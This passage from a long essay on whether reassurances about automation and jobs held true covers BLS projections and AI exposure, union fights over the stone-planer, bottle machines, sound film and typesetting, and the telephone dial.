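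The Bureau's projections were much less accurate for single occupations than for the total. It had projected that the number of telemarketers would fall by 11% between 2008 and 2018, and it fell by 51%. It had projected a 3% fall for computer programmers, and the actual fall was 41%. The number of customer service representatives grew by 32%, not the projected 18%. Some of these errors cancelled out in the total, but that did not help the telemarketers who lost their jobs. The Bureau blamed "do not call" lists and caller ID for most of the lost telemarketing jobs, and offshoring for most of the lost programming jobs. Pessimists who correctly predicted that automation would shrink an occupation were therefore often wrong about the cause.

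For 2019 to 2029 the Bureau projected slow growth for the 27 occupations together. Counts for 2025, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines*, show that three of the largest had already fallen well below their projected levels for 2029:

| Jobs, in millions | 2019 | Projected for 2029 | Actual in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 3.02 | 2.96 | 2.67 |
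| Cashiers | 3.60 | 3.34 | 3.11 |
| Retail salespersons | 4.37 | 4.35 | 4.00 |
| All occupations | 162.8 | 168.8 | 170.3 |

These three come from a list of occupations that the Bureau expects to shrink, so they are not a fair sample of the 27. Online shopping, self-checkout and the pandemic have also cost shops jobs. The reversal for customer service is more striking, because that occupation had been growing so quickly. It lost 130,180 jobs, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, the Daily Herald reported. According to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026), employment in 18 occupations the Bureau had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2% over the same year, while total employment rose by 0.8%. The gap is small, but it is in the direction the pessimists predicted.

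### If the machine can do the new work too

Nearly all the economists' evidence comes from machines that did part of a job and left people the rest, along with any new tasks that the change created. Cash machines, for example, could not sell loans. Bessen notes that demand for graphic designers grew when desktop publishing reduced the need for typographers, and that companies hired more receptionists when they automated their switchboards. An AI system that could do the typographer's work might well be able to do the designer's too. If so, cheaper design would still lead customers to buy more of it, but the system would do the extra work.

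In the arithmetic, s would keep rising for the new occupations as well as the old one. The economists' case therefore depends on people always being able to do some valuable task better or more cheaply than machines.

Bessen explicitly limited his argument to the next ten or twenty years, because markets might become saturated and AI might eventually be able to replace people completely in many more occupations. He presented the paper in 2017, so that period ends between 2027 and 2037. He also relied on the fact that the AI of the time "fails miserably" at many tasks that people do. In 2015 he had given guiding a patient through a difficult medical choice as an example of a lasting human strength. That premise was reasonable then but is much weaker now that people routinely take such questions to chatbots.

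The Bureau of Labor Statistics is similarly cautious. Its factsheet *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* (August 2026) defends the assumption that the future will resemble the past, which "has generally proven strong", but allows that AI may speed up technological progress. The technical note to its *Employment Projections* (2026) warns that if technology advances much faster than it used to, the Bureau's methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results". The projections also assume full employment in the final year, so they can show workers moving between occupations but not AI causing mass unemployment. High projected employment is therefore no evidence against mass unemployment.

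Economists who still expect most jobs to survive reply, among other things, that organisations change slowly. The Bureau says in a technical note that changes to occupations tend to be "gradual, not sudden", because jobs combine many tasks and employers take time to work out how to use a new tool. In February 2025 three of its economists published case studies of how it allows for AI in its projections. It makes such adjustments only on convincing evidence.

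Schickling writes that, nearly four years after the release of ChatGPT, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has generally kept pace with the rest or done better, layoffs are low, and hiring has slowed throughout the labour market. He concludes that AI is still in its "ATM phase", doing single tasks, and that large job losses usually come only when firms reorganise their work around a technology. He makes an exception for occupations built around a very narrow set of activities, such as switchboard operating.

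His claim about exposed occupations seems to conflict with the fall in the 18 occupations that the Bureau flagged, though the two may define exposure differently. A study by Broady, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, shows how much the definition matters. She compared 73 occupations that had both a 2025 score for how well AI applies to their work and one of Frey and Osborne's risk scores. Between 2019 and 2024, jobs and wages grew overall in the occupations to which AI applies best, but the occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated at high or moderate risk did worse than the low-risk ones. So Frey and Osborne seem to have been partly right about which jobs would struggle, even though far fewer than 47% of jobs have disappeared.

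Christopher Pissarides, who won the Nobel prize in economics for work on labour markets, made a more modest claim when he told Letzing that "different groups will be hit differently by AI" and that the safest jobs would be those that need empathy. The claim about empathy is a forecast about the nature of the remaining tasks, so the objection to Bessen's forecast would apply to it too if people came to accept empathy from a machine.

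Schickling's comparison with cash machines also shows the limits of employment figures as forecasts. In 2005 tellers had 25 years of steady employment behind them, and they could not have predicted from those figures that the decline was about five years away. Today's job counts are good evidence that AI has not yet done to most occupations what phones did to tellers, but much weaker evidence about when, or whether, it will.

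## The view that the reassurances were bargaining claims

Economists check a reassurance against later job counts, as they would any other forecast. Many sociologists and labour historians would first ask what the speaker was trying to get. If a union says that only its members can run a machine, and employers hire accordingly, the claim comes true partly because the union made it. On this view, one should judge a reassurance by what the speaker gained from it.

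### Who may do the work

The best-known theory of such contests is in *The System of Professions* (1988), by the American sociologist Andrew Abbott. Its central idea is jurisdiction, an occupation's recognised right to do a certain kind of work and keep others from doing it. Neighbouring occupations compete for jurisdiction, so one can usually gain it only if another loses it. A new machine reopens the contest because it eliminates some tasks and creates others, such as running the machine, that no occupation has a recognised right to yet.

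Abbott argues that occupations make their claims to three audiences. Lawmakers and courts want exact definitions, such as a list of acts that only a doctor may perform. The public wants a simple picture, in which doctors cure and architects design. In the workplace, the third audience, the division of work is less clear, and an experienced nurse may do much of what is officially reserved for doctors. An occupation can therefore tell the public that a task needs its members even when everyone in the workplace knows that other people often do it.

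Another sociologist, Thomas Gieryn, coined the term "boundary work" in 1983 for the way people describe their own activity to set it apart from a rival's. One of his examples was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London. Tyndall presented science as practical and tested by experiment when he contrasted scientists with the clergy, but as theoretical and pursued for its own sake when he contrasted them with engineers, who could claim credit for useful inventions. Gieryn thought both descriptions were true, and that Tyndall stressed whichever one helped at the time.

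### The stonecutters fight the planer

The stone-planer smoothed building stone and cut mouldings, doing the work of seven or eight men with hammers and chisels. American stoneyards adopted it between about 1895 and 1915. Some stonecutters said that planed stone soon fell apart, and in 1893 a writer in their journal wrote that its surface rotted. According to Barnett, the trade had long understood that planed stone was as durable as hand-cut stone, as long as the machine did not cut so deep that it bruised the block.

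In 1903 the secretary of a local union wrote to the same journal about a building in Pennsylvania that was reportedly crumbling. He did not know how its stone had been cut, but he wrote that if it was machine work, "what a splendid lever we would have in condemning cut stone".

The stonecutters also had rules about machines. In 1896 the Chicago union struck and won a limit of eight hours a day on the use of each planer, so the contractors bought more planers. In 1898 the union won a minimum number of hand cutters per machine. In June 1899 it stopped every planer in the city, leaving more than $100,000 worth of machinery idle. The ban lasted until the building strike of 1900, when the contractors set up a rival union that accepted machines without restriction.

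The national union tried to keep planed stone out of cities that had no planers. The ban depended on members near the quarries refusing the work, but they tended to say, with regret, that they had already finished it. Barnett notes that a branch would often favour the ban one year and decide the next, after local contractors had installed planers, that the planer was an economic necessity. The union repealed the ban in 1908.

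Barnett estimates that there were 20,000 to 25,000 stonecutters in the United States in 1900 and that about half had lost their place in the trade by 1915. The price of Bedford limestone in Chicago fell from $1.85 a cubic foot to about $1.13, but this did not save their jobs because builders were turning to concrete and terracotta. Actual displacement was therefore as large as potential displacement.

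The stonecutters still gained something from the fight. With the help of the other building unions, the St. Louis branch kept planers out from 1900 until 1915, which gave its members fifteen more years of work, whatever effect planers had on stone. Across the country, the stonecutters who remained got pay rises only slightly smaller than those of the well-organised granite-cutters.

### The bottle blowers claim the machine

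Two unions faced the first successful bottle machines, which were semi-automatic and made wide-mouthed jars. The Flint Glass Workers wanted the labour to cost as much for a machine-made jar as for a hand-made one. The manufacturer, D. C. Ripley, stopped making such jars and licensed the machine to non-union factories.

The Glass Bottle Blowers had seen what the machine could do before it reached them. In 1897 their president, Denis Hayes, told Ball Brothers, the largest maker of fruit jars, that the union would not interfere with the machines but expected the firm to employ union labour, and he asked it to prefer his members. The Flints then claimed the same jobs, arguing that the machine pressed glass and pressing was their work. The Blowers argued that it made bottles and put bottle blowers out of work. Employers played the two unions off against each other, but by 1905 the Blowers had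 mostly won, because factories still needed their members to blow the bottles that machines could not make.

Barnett estimates that these machines could have displaced about 1,500 of some 6,000 blowers. Almost none were displaced, because bottle production rose by nearly half between 1899 and 1904. Price had little to do with the increase, since the bottle is a small part of the cost of most bottled goods. People were drinking more bottled beer, for instance, and wanted food in glass for hygiene.

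The Owens machine, in use from 1905, was fully automatic. In 1906 its makers put the labour cost of 144 pint beer bottles at 10 cents, against $1.47 by hand. The Blowers tried to share out the remaining work, train fewer apprentices and encourage the semi-automatic machines, which still employed skilled men. They did not press for jobs on the Owens machine. From 1909 they also accepted lower piece rates, but Barnett judged that this did almost nothing to prevent displacement. Between 1907 and 1924 the number of hand blowers and semi-automatic operators fell from nearly 10,000 to about 1,500.

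### When claiming the machine works

Barnett's comparison of the four machines suggests that the machine mattered more than the union's policy:

| Machine | Hand workers matched by one operator | Union's main policy | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype | 4 | Claim the machine for members | Very small after the first years |
| Semi-automatic bottle machine | 4 | Claim the machine (Blowers) | Very small |
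| Stone-planer | 8 | Ban or restrict it | About half the trade |
| Owens bottle machine | 18 | Share work, limit apprentices, cut piece rates | At least half the hand blowers in ten years |

Employers will agree to put skilled workers on a machine if the old skill makes the machine produce more, if the machine is expensive to keep, and if skilled workers do not cost too much more than unskilled ones. Suppose a jar machine costs $1 an hour to own and run, a skilled operator earns 50 cents an hour and an unskilled one 20 cents. The skilled operator makes 300 jars an hour, so each jar costs half a cent. The unskilled operator lowers the hourly cost to $1.20 but has to make 240 jars an hour to match that price. If he is more than a fifth slower than the skilled operator, each jar costs more, even though he earns less than half the wage. If the machine cost nothing, he could be 60% slower before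 the jars cost more.

Attendants had no influence on the speed of the Owens machine, and in 1905 a blower earned three or four times as much as a labourer, so the union had no case for employing blowers on it. Attendants didn't control the speed of the later "flow and feed" automatic machines either, but by then blowers earned only about twice as much as labourers, and employers were willing to pay a little extra for them. About a third of the 2,000 men who had been running semi-automatic machines in 1917 found work on the flow and feed machines, at wages not far above a labourer's.

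Barnett thought that opposing a machine might work for a time if the machine saved little money and the union controlled all the other workers the employer needed. But both unions that tried it, the Flints and the stonecutters, drove work to non-union labour and lost the chance to bargain over the machine. He concluded that unions could alter the amount of displacement "within only very narrow limits", and were much better at protecting the pay of those who stayed. Non-union printing offices also chose trained printers to run the Linotype, though no union rule required them to.

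The bargaining view is limited in what it can explain, because a bargaining claim can decide which of two unions gets a job, or delay a machine in one city, but it seldom decides how many jobs there will be.

### The musicians appeal to the audience

Sound film left cinema musicians with very little to claim, because theatres could run without anyone who played an instrument. Until 1928 about a third of the professional members of the American Federation of Musicians had worked in theatres, according to its journal, International Musician (1931). Variety (November 1928) reported that the Loew chain had dropped around 125 musicians in and near New York and that there was little hope of their return. The following year TIME asked whether musicians would be displaced as the horse had been.

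In October 1929 the union began appealing to the public through advertisements in some 600 newspapers, with a picture of a robot plucking a harp beside a howling dog, as TIME's *Weber v. Robots* describes. The trade paper Exhibitors Herald-World (1929) reported a budget of $500,000, drawn from a defence fund to which 30,000 theatre musicians had contributed. In the advertisements, the union asked whether the robot was a success as an entertainer and warned that if audiences accepted it, "a deplorable decline in the Art of Music is inevitable". Cinema owners replied that the players on the soundtrack were human too, and that film brought better music to more people.

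Readers could join the Music Defense League by mailing a coupon. In March 1930 the union announced that 1,785,229 people had done so in sixty days. Signing committed them to nothing, and they could still go to the talkies. A Montana newspaper predicted that people would keep preferring mechanical music because it was cheaper and reached isolated places.

The union had spent an estimated $1.1 million by the end of 1931, according to Black Gate's *A Robot Has No Soul* (2018), which adds that the original budget would have given $100 to each of the 5,000 members already out of work. In August 1931 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that 9,885 theatre musicians, about half the total, had lost their jobs in two years, according to *The Birth of the Talkies*. Black Gate puts the loss at more than 80% by the end of the year but gives no source. By 1936 the New York branch had decided that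 publicity had failed and was holding mass meetings instead, according to Local 802 AFM.

### What the view predicts

If reassurances are bargaining moves, they should change with the audience, as the musicians' did. Newspaper readers heard about art and the soul, while members reading the union's journal in 1931 heard about employment, including the awkward fact that theatres had employed hardly a tenth of them before the film industry grew up. Joseph Weber, the union's president, also offered the same audience both alarm and comfort. His 1931 forecast that the public would tire of mechanical music came just after a warning, which Smithsonian magazine also reprints, that soon the only living thing at a cinema would be the ticket seller. Together they gave readers a reason to act and a reason to think they would win. In 1920 AT&T also addressed its assurances to a particular audience, the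 operators it still needed.

On this view, claims should also become firmer when a negotiation is near. The bottle blowers met the manufacturers every August to fix wages and rules. In 1905, when the manufacturers wanted lower piece rates, Hayes replied that lower rates would not stop the Owens machine and that he believed the men it displaced would find other jobs. In 1907, when the manufacturers wanted more apprentices, the union's negotiators warned of "a surplus of idle men". The manufacturers' arguments served their own interests too. In 1909 they asked for a 50% cut, arguing that cheap hand labour would make new machines unprofitable while they were still experimental, and that their owners would then give them up.

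This is suggestive, but an honest forecaster would also have grown more worried, because the number of Owens machines more than doubled between 1905 and 1907. A better test would compare what union officers said in the weeks before the August meeting with what they said during the rest of the year.

Finally, a serious bargaining claim should come with a rule or a threat. The stonecutters struck, and the printers' union required that its own tradesmen run the machines. The musicians' coupon carried no threat. The musicians did much better in 1942, when they refused to make records until the record companies agreed to pay into a union fund. The companies could not replace them the way the cinemas had.

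Without predictions like these, no statement by a union could count against the bargaining view. A calm statement could be explained as protecting members' standing, and a fearful one as asking for concessions.

### Believing one's own case

One weakness of the view is that it assumes speakers privately hold one estimate and announce another, when people can come to believe what they say for advantage. Little and Nunnari's experiment on ballot propositions suggests this, as does *Self-Persuasion* (2022), a study of international debating competitions by Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele. The organisers assign sides at random, yet debaters shifted their beliefs about the facts towards the side they had to argue, and a large increase in the reward for accuracy did not remove the effect.

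Some of the evidence from the trades looks more like sincere belief than calculation. The stonecutters' branches that changed their minds about the planer seem to have believed what they said each time. The man who hoped for a splendid lever published his hope in a journal that employers could read, which would be odd if he were scheming.

Hayes's reassurance is harder to explain as a bargaining claim. In 1905 he told the union's own convention, with no manufacturers to bargain with, that the Owens machine could make only heavy bottles. He was wrong, and by 1915 the machine was successfully making light prescription bottles. But he may have wanted to keep his members calm. He also urged them at the same time to take fewer apprentices as a precaution, so he was not relying entirely on his forecast.

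If a speaker has come to believe the claim, he has no better estimate to give employers or members in private. In 1932 Weber still insisted that the League's members, by then supposedly three million, would come to the aid of live music. The advertisements had stopped and the orchestras had gone, so he had little left to win from the cinemas by saying it, though he still had a union to lead.

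## Printers and the typesetting machine: did they believe what they said?

It is hard to tell what Joseph Weber expected in 1932, because by then he had no decisions left to make that would have shown it. American printers made many such decisions. Between 1888 and 1974 their union, the International Typographical Union, wrote rules about who could run typesetting machines, helped its members learn to use them, and voted repeatedly on whether to allow newer ones. Some of these choices cost members money, which makes them better evidence of what printers believed than their officers' speeches.

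### How many jobs the Linotype took

By 1904 a Linotype operator set 4,000 to 6,000 ems an hour on average, and Barnett counted one operator as equal to four hand compositors. His estimate of the potential displacement has three steps:

1. Manufacturers built 8,618 Linotypes between 1887 and 1903. Just under 1,000 of them went abroad or out of use, so about 7,500 were running in the United States and Canada at the start of 1904. At four compositors each, that makes 30,000 jobs.
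2. Many offices ran two or three shifts. The union's returns showed 10,604 operators on 7,129 typesetting machines of all makes, or about one and a half per machine. This raises the estimate to 45,000.
3. Operators worked about eight hours a day, while hand compositors had worked about ten. Taking off a fifth leaves 36,000.

The 1900 census counted 15,875 women printers and compositors in the United States, about 15% of the total, so the trade had roughly 106,000 people. Barnett's figure of 36,000 is about a third of that.

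However, the figure overstates what printers stood to lose because it leaves out the new jobs at the keyboard. At one and a half operators per machine, about 11,000 people, nearly all of them printers, worked on 7,500 Linotypes. Subtracting those jobs leaves perhaps 25,000 at risk, before counting any growth in demand for type.

The early losses were still heavy. In 1895 the secretary of the union's New York branch reported on 15 offices that had installed a total of 293 Linotypes. They had employed 1,512 printers before the machines and 968 afterwards, a fall of 36%. The country was in a depression at the time, and the report did not separate its effects from those of the machine.

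Even so, each Linotype had put fewer than two printers out of work, partly because the offices chose between 300 and 400 of their own compositors to run the machines, and partly because these operators were still slow, averaging 3,445 ems an hour. Publishers also began setting more type almost at once. Because hand-setting was expensive, they had been filling space with "plate matter", columns that arrived ready-made, and most offices with machines now stopped using it. Editors threw out finished articles more freely, since replacing them was cheap.

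From about 1897 the extra demand outweighed the savings in labour. Newspapers competed by adding pages, and book printers competed on price. The American Bookmaker, a trade journal, had complained in 1896 that fewer than one in ten firms with machines was making more profit than before. By 1900, printers and publishers generally believed that the newspapers that had installed Linotypes around 1895 employed as many printers as before. De Vinne had forecast in 1889 that the machines would make more work, and after several bad years his forecast had come true.

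### What the union claimed, and what its rules gave away

Printers had long expected a typesetting machine. In 1887 three well-known typesetters published a book about the races in which compositors competed for prize money, and wrote that "the wealth of a Croesus" awaited whoever invented a machine to replace setting by hand. Wright (2026) quotes the passage in *Twilight of the Velocipede* and counts at least 300 patents for such machines in America and Europe during the 19th century. So the printers who were not much alarmed in 1890 had repeatedly heard the idea and seen it fail.

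In June 1888, when fewer than 100 machines were running, most of them experimental, the union's annual convention voted to recognise them. It told local branches to seek union operators, at pay equal to a hand compositor's, but made no claim about skill. The union made that claim in 1890, when it resolved that the main factor in running the machines economically was "the employment of highly skilled and intelligent labor", according to its own centenary notice, *Just Another Line of Type* (1952). It had asked for the jobs two years before it gave this reason for having them, as a bargainer might. It also had little experience to base the claim on, since manufacturers had built only 235 Linotypes by the end of 1890.

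Many members seem to have thought the machine would not matter much. Printers were at first reluctant to operate the Linotype, which Barnett found curious, and the 1890 convention had to urge them to learn. A printer who expected the machine to replace hand-setting had good reason to learn it early. Some may simply have disliked the work, but the reluctance is the best evidence of wishful thinking in this case, because it put the printers' own jobs at risk.

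If the printers had been fooling themselves about the machine, they stopped as soon as they had reliable figures. In February 1891 the Indianapolis branch sent two members to New York to watch the machines. They reported that operators averaged 3,000 ems an hour and could probably reach 4,000, which turned out to be about right. The union published their findings, and that summer's convention used them to demand an eight-hour day and payment by time for machine work.

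Barnett's test of what they believed concerns apprentices. By custom, an apprentice could do any work in a printing office, but the union made an exception of the Linotype and kept changing the terms:

| Year | What the union allowed apprentices to do on the machine |
|---|---|
| 1893 | Work on it in the last year of training, at two-thirds of an operator's pay |
| 1894 | Work on it in the last six weeks, at full pay, and only with a formal indenture, which few had |
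| 1899 | Practise in the last three months, though the employer could not use what they set |
| 1903 | Work on it in the last three months, at a learner's rate |

Barnett took these rules as a sign of fear, since a union sure of its claim would not have needed them.

The argument is weaker for the 1890s than for 1903. Apprentices learned the machine much faster than hand compositors who had lost their jobs, and most of those older men had to learn it or leave the trade. A union could be sure that the Linotype required a printer's training and still want to keep the machine jobs for men of fifty, since an apprentice near the end of his time had most of that training too. By 1903 this motive had largely gone, because the displaced men had either found jobs or given up. The union still loosened the rule only slightly, as one would expect if its members were afraid. But the rule was a kind of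 insurance, and people insure against things they think unlikely, so the printers may have believed their claim without being certain of it.

The claim that Linotypes needed skilled printers was largely true. Employers in several cities tried running the machines with unskilled labour and gave up. Printers also ran them in non-union offices and in the other countries that adopted the machine. If the union had been forcing employers to overpay, its share of male operators should have fallen over time, but it rose from 92% in 1901 to about 94% in 1904. According to Barnett, this was because a Linotype's output depended directly on the operator's skill. Everything a hand compositor knew was still useful, except where each letter lay in the type case.

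Labour leaders did not always give that explanation. D. F. Kennedy, an organiser for the American Federation of Labor, told a federal commission that typists would be running the machines if the union had not forced employers to use typesetters, which contradicts the resolution of 1890. The bargaining view can explain the difference, since the union had to persuade employers that printers were worth the money, while an organiser had reason to show what a union could do.

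The forecasting view fits the Linotype years best. The skill claim was right about who would run the machines, and De Vinne was right that there would be more work. Bargaining explains the restrictions on apprentices, and wishful thinking explains at most the reluctance of the first two or three years.

### Who lost, and what the others gained

The printers who lost out were mostly older men who had specialised in setting plain columns of text and could not work the keyboard fast enough. At first they took occasional shifts as substitutes in offices that still set type by hand. As those offices disappeared, some moved to small towns without the machine, and others left printing. A few groups rented their own premises and sold type to publishers at less than the union's rate, and the union's branches were very reluctant to punish them.

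Barnett gives no total for the unemployed. The nearest figure comes from the separate union of German-language printers, which had about 1,300 members. In October 1893, early in the depression, 20% of its members were out of work. Branches tried to help by limiting members to five days' work a week, and several of the larger ones bought or rented Linotypes for members to practise on. Barnett doubted that even a proper system of unemployment benefit would have kept the older men in the trade.

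Women also did badly. They were about 15% of printers in 1900 but only 5% of machine operators in 1904. Wright reports that the union's Boston branch first invited women to join in 1886, after they set type faster than the men in a public contest. *Defending "The Art Preservative"* describes machine typesetting as a crisis for male control of the trade, to which the union responded by securing the machines for its mostly male members.

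Those who stayed gained a great deal. By 1904, between 80% and 90% of union operators worked 48 hours a week or less. In the ten largest cities, the average day rate for hand-setting in 1891 was 39.6 cents per 1,000 ems, which took about an hour to set. Machine operators averaged 51 cents an hour in 1904. Ten hours of hand-setting had therefore paid about $3.96, and eight hours of machine work paid $4.08. Many operators also earned more than the union's minimum, which few hand compositors had done. Work became steadier, and the "tramp" printers who had travelled from town to town looking for it almost disappeared.

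The work was also more exhausting. In the 1880s the union had issued rules for typesetting races and supplied the referees. By 1903 its laws forbade members to take part in speed contests, because it did not want anyone to get exaggerated ideas of how much an operator should produce. Barnett thought such rules did not slow operators down.

### The same claim against the computer

The union was still growing sixty years later. It had 38,364 members in 1902 and 89,639 in 1952, although several groups of other printing workers had left in between to form their own unions. Membership peaked at about 120,000 in the late 1960s, according to APWU's *Newspaper Union Survives 150 Years of Changes, Then All But Disappears* (2003), an article in the American postal workers' magazine.

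By then two new techniques had appeared. In teletypesetting, a typist recorded a story on punched tape, which ran the casting machine, so one typist at a news agency could set the same story for many newspapers at once. By 1951 the Associated Press was selling stories on tape. In photocomposition, photographic images of letters replaced metal type, and computers made the process much faster.

The main fight took place in New York, where the union's branch, Local 6, was so powerful that people called it "Big Six". *Adapt or Resist?* (Parker, 2022) follows the fight from 1948 to 1974. The 1948 contract barred the city's daily newspapers from using any substitute process unless the printers were on strike. In 1952, the union's centenary notice listed the resolution about skilled labour among its milestones. That year, about 3,000 teletypesetting units were in use elsewhere in the country, but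 none in the composing rooms of the city's dailies.

Barnett's test gives a much clearer answer here than it did for the Linotype. Members who thought the new equipment still needed them would have had no reason to ban it, and they paid heavily to keep it out. In 1948 they voted 5,902 to 993 to give more to the strike fund, which raised their total contributions to a tenth of their earnings. In 1961 their bargaining committee advised them to reject a contract that allowed some tape machines, because it would bring "loss of job opportunities and serious unemployment for our members".

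The members first rejected that contract, then narrowly accepted it. Its terms made tape expensive. A newspaper had to train twice as many operators as it needed, in a 70-week course that cost $2,000 a head, and put a printer in charge of every three automatic machines. By 1962 only newspapers that also printed editions outside New York found tape worth using. Under another rule, unrelated to skill, newspaper printers reset advertisements that had arrived ready to print and then melted the type down, a practice that lasted more than a century according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019).

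Local 6 struck in December 1962, leaving the city without its daily papers for 114 days. *Working-Class New York* (Freeman, 2000) reports that the settlement limited the use of tape, banned layoffs because of it and gave the printers a share of the savings. In 1965 the branch won a veto over new machines. When the New York Post tried to install a typesetting computer that year, the union asked for half of what the paper would save in wages, without disputing that the computer could set type. The publisher, Dorothy Schiff, called this an "enormous tribute" and got rid of the computer, according to TIME's *Newsmen v. Printers*.

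The members' votes show what they wanted:

| Year | Contract | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Printers to run the new machines, none installed yet | 657 | 60 |
| 1961 | Some tape machines allowed (second vote) | 3,798 | 3,548 |
| 1963 | Limited use of tape from outside (second vote) | 2,562 | 1,763 |
| 1965 | Veto over new machines | 442 | 28 |
| 1974 | Unlimited automation, with jobs guaranteed for life | 1,009 | 41 |

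Parker argues that a union whose members all do the same job will fight a machine that threatens it, unless most of them expect to stay employed. The printers hardly resisted the Linotype, but they fought the tape machine for a quarter of a century. By Parker's reasoning, most of them expected to keep their jobs after the first but not after the second. They may also have been resigned to the Linotype in the 1890s, when the union's president called it "futile to attempt to stay the tide".

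The union could also take a warning too lightly. The Long Island Star-Journal, a small daily, told Local 6 that it would go out of business unless it could automate. The branch refused and struck in March 1968, and the paper closed for good. Employers often say they are short of money in negotiations, so the printers had some reason to doubt this one. TIME had also pointed out in 1965 that printers who lost newspaper jobs could find work in other print shops.

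In September 1973 Bertram Powers, the president of Local 6, went to a trade show disguised as an apprentice and asked a salesman whether a new photocomposing machine was worthwhile. According to History of Information, the salesman replied that it was worthwhile enough to make union printers irrelevant. The following spring, during a dispute with the printers, the Daily News produced the paper on its own machines, and members of the other unions crossed the picket line.

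Local 6 had lost most of its power to stop the papers, but it still won generous terms. The Times and the Daily News could automate as they liked for eleven years, and in return they guaranteed jobs for life to 1,785 printers and regular substitutes, 810 of them at the Times (History of Information, *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*). Each printer also received six months' paid leave and could take a bonus for retiring early, which Freeman puts at $2,500 and Parker at up to $15,000. The publishers probably accepted because the guarantee would cost less each year as printers retired, and because the settlement permanently ended the union's veto.

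While the members voted, an elderly printer entertained the hall with an off-key "After You've Gone", according to TIME's *New York Goes Modern*. The New York Times set its last issue by Linotype in July 1978.

In a 1981 interview reproduced in History Matters' *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft*, Helen Zalph, a printer at the Daily News, said, "Our union held back as long as we could," and called the guarantee "kind of a miracle". In the old composing room, printers chased off anyone from another trade who touched the metal. By 1981 they no longer needed to know typefaces or sizes, because "the computer knows it". Reporters had their own terminals, and the printers could not see whether reporters were correcting their own stories.

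Zalph estimated that the room had half as many printers as when the system came in and did almost double the work, and that it could have done much more "if there were call for it". Taken literally, this means each printer was producing about four times as much as before, roughly the gain the Linotype had brought. In the 1890s customers had eventually wanted more than four times as much type, but by 1981 the paper wanted only twice as much, which is an elasticity of 0.5 in the employment formula. The claim about skill had also failed, because once a reporter had typed a story into the computer, nobody needed to set it again.

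In the computer years, the union's claims are best explained as bargaining. It kept claiming work on the machines for printers, but its members did not expect that work to require them, and they voted and struck accordingly. The 1974 guarantee was also a reassurance. It promised the printers it covered that no machine would take their livelihood, and the promise held because the employers had signed it.

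Historians judge the deal differently depending on which printers they have in mind. Freeman calls it "a magnificent accomplishment" that a generation of printers lived out their lives in security while the occupation nearly died out. Parker points out that with no new jobs there were no new members, so the contract slowly killed the local. The Washington Post signed a similar guarantee in 1974, when it employed about 1,000 printers. By October 1980 about 500 remained, pasting strips of paper onto pages, and the last took severance after late 2000. In Detroit, newspapers offered about 90 workers $70,000 each to give up their guarantees, according to the Communications Workers of America.

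The International Typographical Union joined the Communications Workers in 1986, with about 45,000 members left. The printing division that succeeded it dissolved in August 2019 because it had lost so many members, the Buffalo Newspaper Guild (2019) reported.

British compositors resisted just as stubbornly and fared worse. According to the bookseller Richard Ford Manuscripts, a leaflet, apparently British, reprinted the New York Times report of the 1974 agreement as "compulsory reading" for newspaper workers. The sociologist Cynthia Cockburn interviewed fifty skilled print craftsmen for *Brothers* (1983), which is mainly about how men use technology to assert their dominance at work. If she is right, the compositors were defending their standing as men as well as their wages, and so had another motive to believe that nobody else could do the job. In January 1986 Rupert Murdoch's company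 moved its four national newspapers to a new plant at Wapping, in east London, where journalists typed their stories straight into the computer system. It dismissed about 5,500 print workers who had gone on strike. They picketed the plant for a year, then settled for compensation without getting their jobs back.

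## Telephone operators and the dial: right for how long, and for whom?

Unlike the New York printers, American telephone operators never had a veto over the machine that threatened their jobs. Their union was young, and by the early 1920s company unions had replaced it, so most of their reassurance came from their employer. For thirty years the employer resisted the dial and praised its operators. Then, while installing the dial, it told them it would still need them.

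### Why AT&T kept its operators

The first exchange with automatic switching opened in La Porte, Indiana, in November 1892, according to *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019). Strowger had offered his system to the Bell companies, the group that AT&T came to head, but they did not reply. In 1910 only about 300,000 of more than 11 million American subscribers could make their own connections, and nearly all of those 300,000 were customers of small independent companies.

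Bell managers thought an operator gave better service than a machine could. In the early decades she looked after 50 to 100 customers and knew them by name. If nobody answered, she might try to find the person around town, or take a message and ring again later. She also made wake-up calls, gave out the weather and called the police. The independent companies, by contrast, advertised that a machine could not listen in on a call or make an operator's mistakes.

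Dialling also moved work from the company to the customer, and some customers resented it. In May 1930 the US Senate ordered the telephone company to remove the dial telephones from the Senate side of the Capitol, complaining that senators now had to do an operator's job. Some senators preferred the dial, and a compromise let each senator choose.

The managers' praise was probably not wishful thinking, because a machine that did the job more cheaply would have saved them money. AT&T began testing automatic equipment in 1902 and found that it neither saved much money nor improved service. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute much of the delay to how many other tasks depended on the operator. She timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped people who had the wrong number. Callers also asked for exchanges by name, which a dial with ten holes could not transmit. AT&T eventually solved this by printing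 letters beside the numerals, so a caller who wanted PENnsylvania 5280 dialled P, E and N before the number.

Their model of the problem has one task, here switching, that enters into everything else the company does. Each activity costs less if the company automates switching, less again if it automates the activity's own task, and less if both tasks use the same method, because they then fit together. Suppose an activity would cost 100 without any of these savings, each automated task saves 15, and a matching method saves 20:

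| | Cost of the activity |
|---|---|
| Everything manual | 100 − 20 = 80 |
| Only switching automated | 100 − 15 = 85 |
| Everything automated | 100 − 15 − 15 − 20 = 50 |

A company that automates only the switchboard ends up worse off. It gains when it changes the rest of its operation too, but each change has a fixed cost that a small exchange may never earn back.

Large cities were harder to serve with operators because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers. A service area with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections. As a city's network grew, more calls had to pass through several operators, and the cost of each additional customer rose. In 1917 AT&T's engineers advised its regional companies to adopt the dial in large cities with several exchanges and to keep operators in smaller ones. By 1930, 32% of Bell telephones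 had dials, and by 1940, 60% did.

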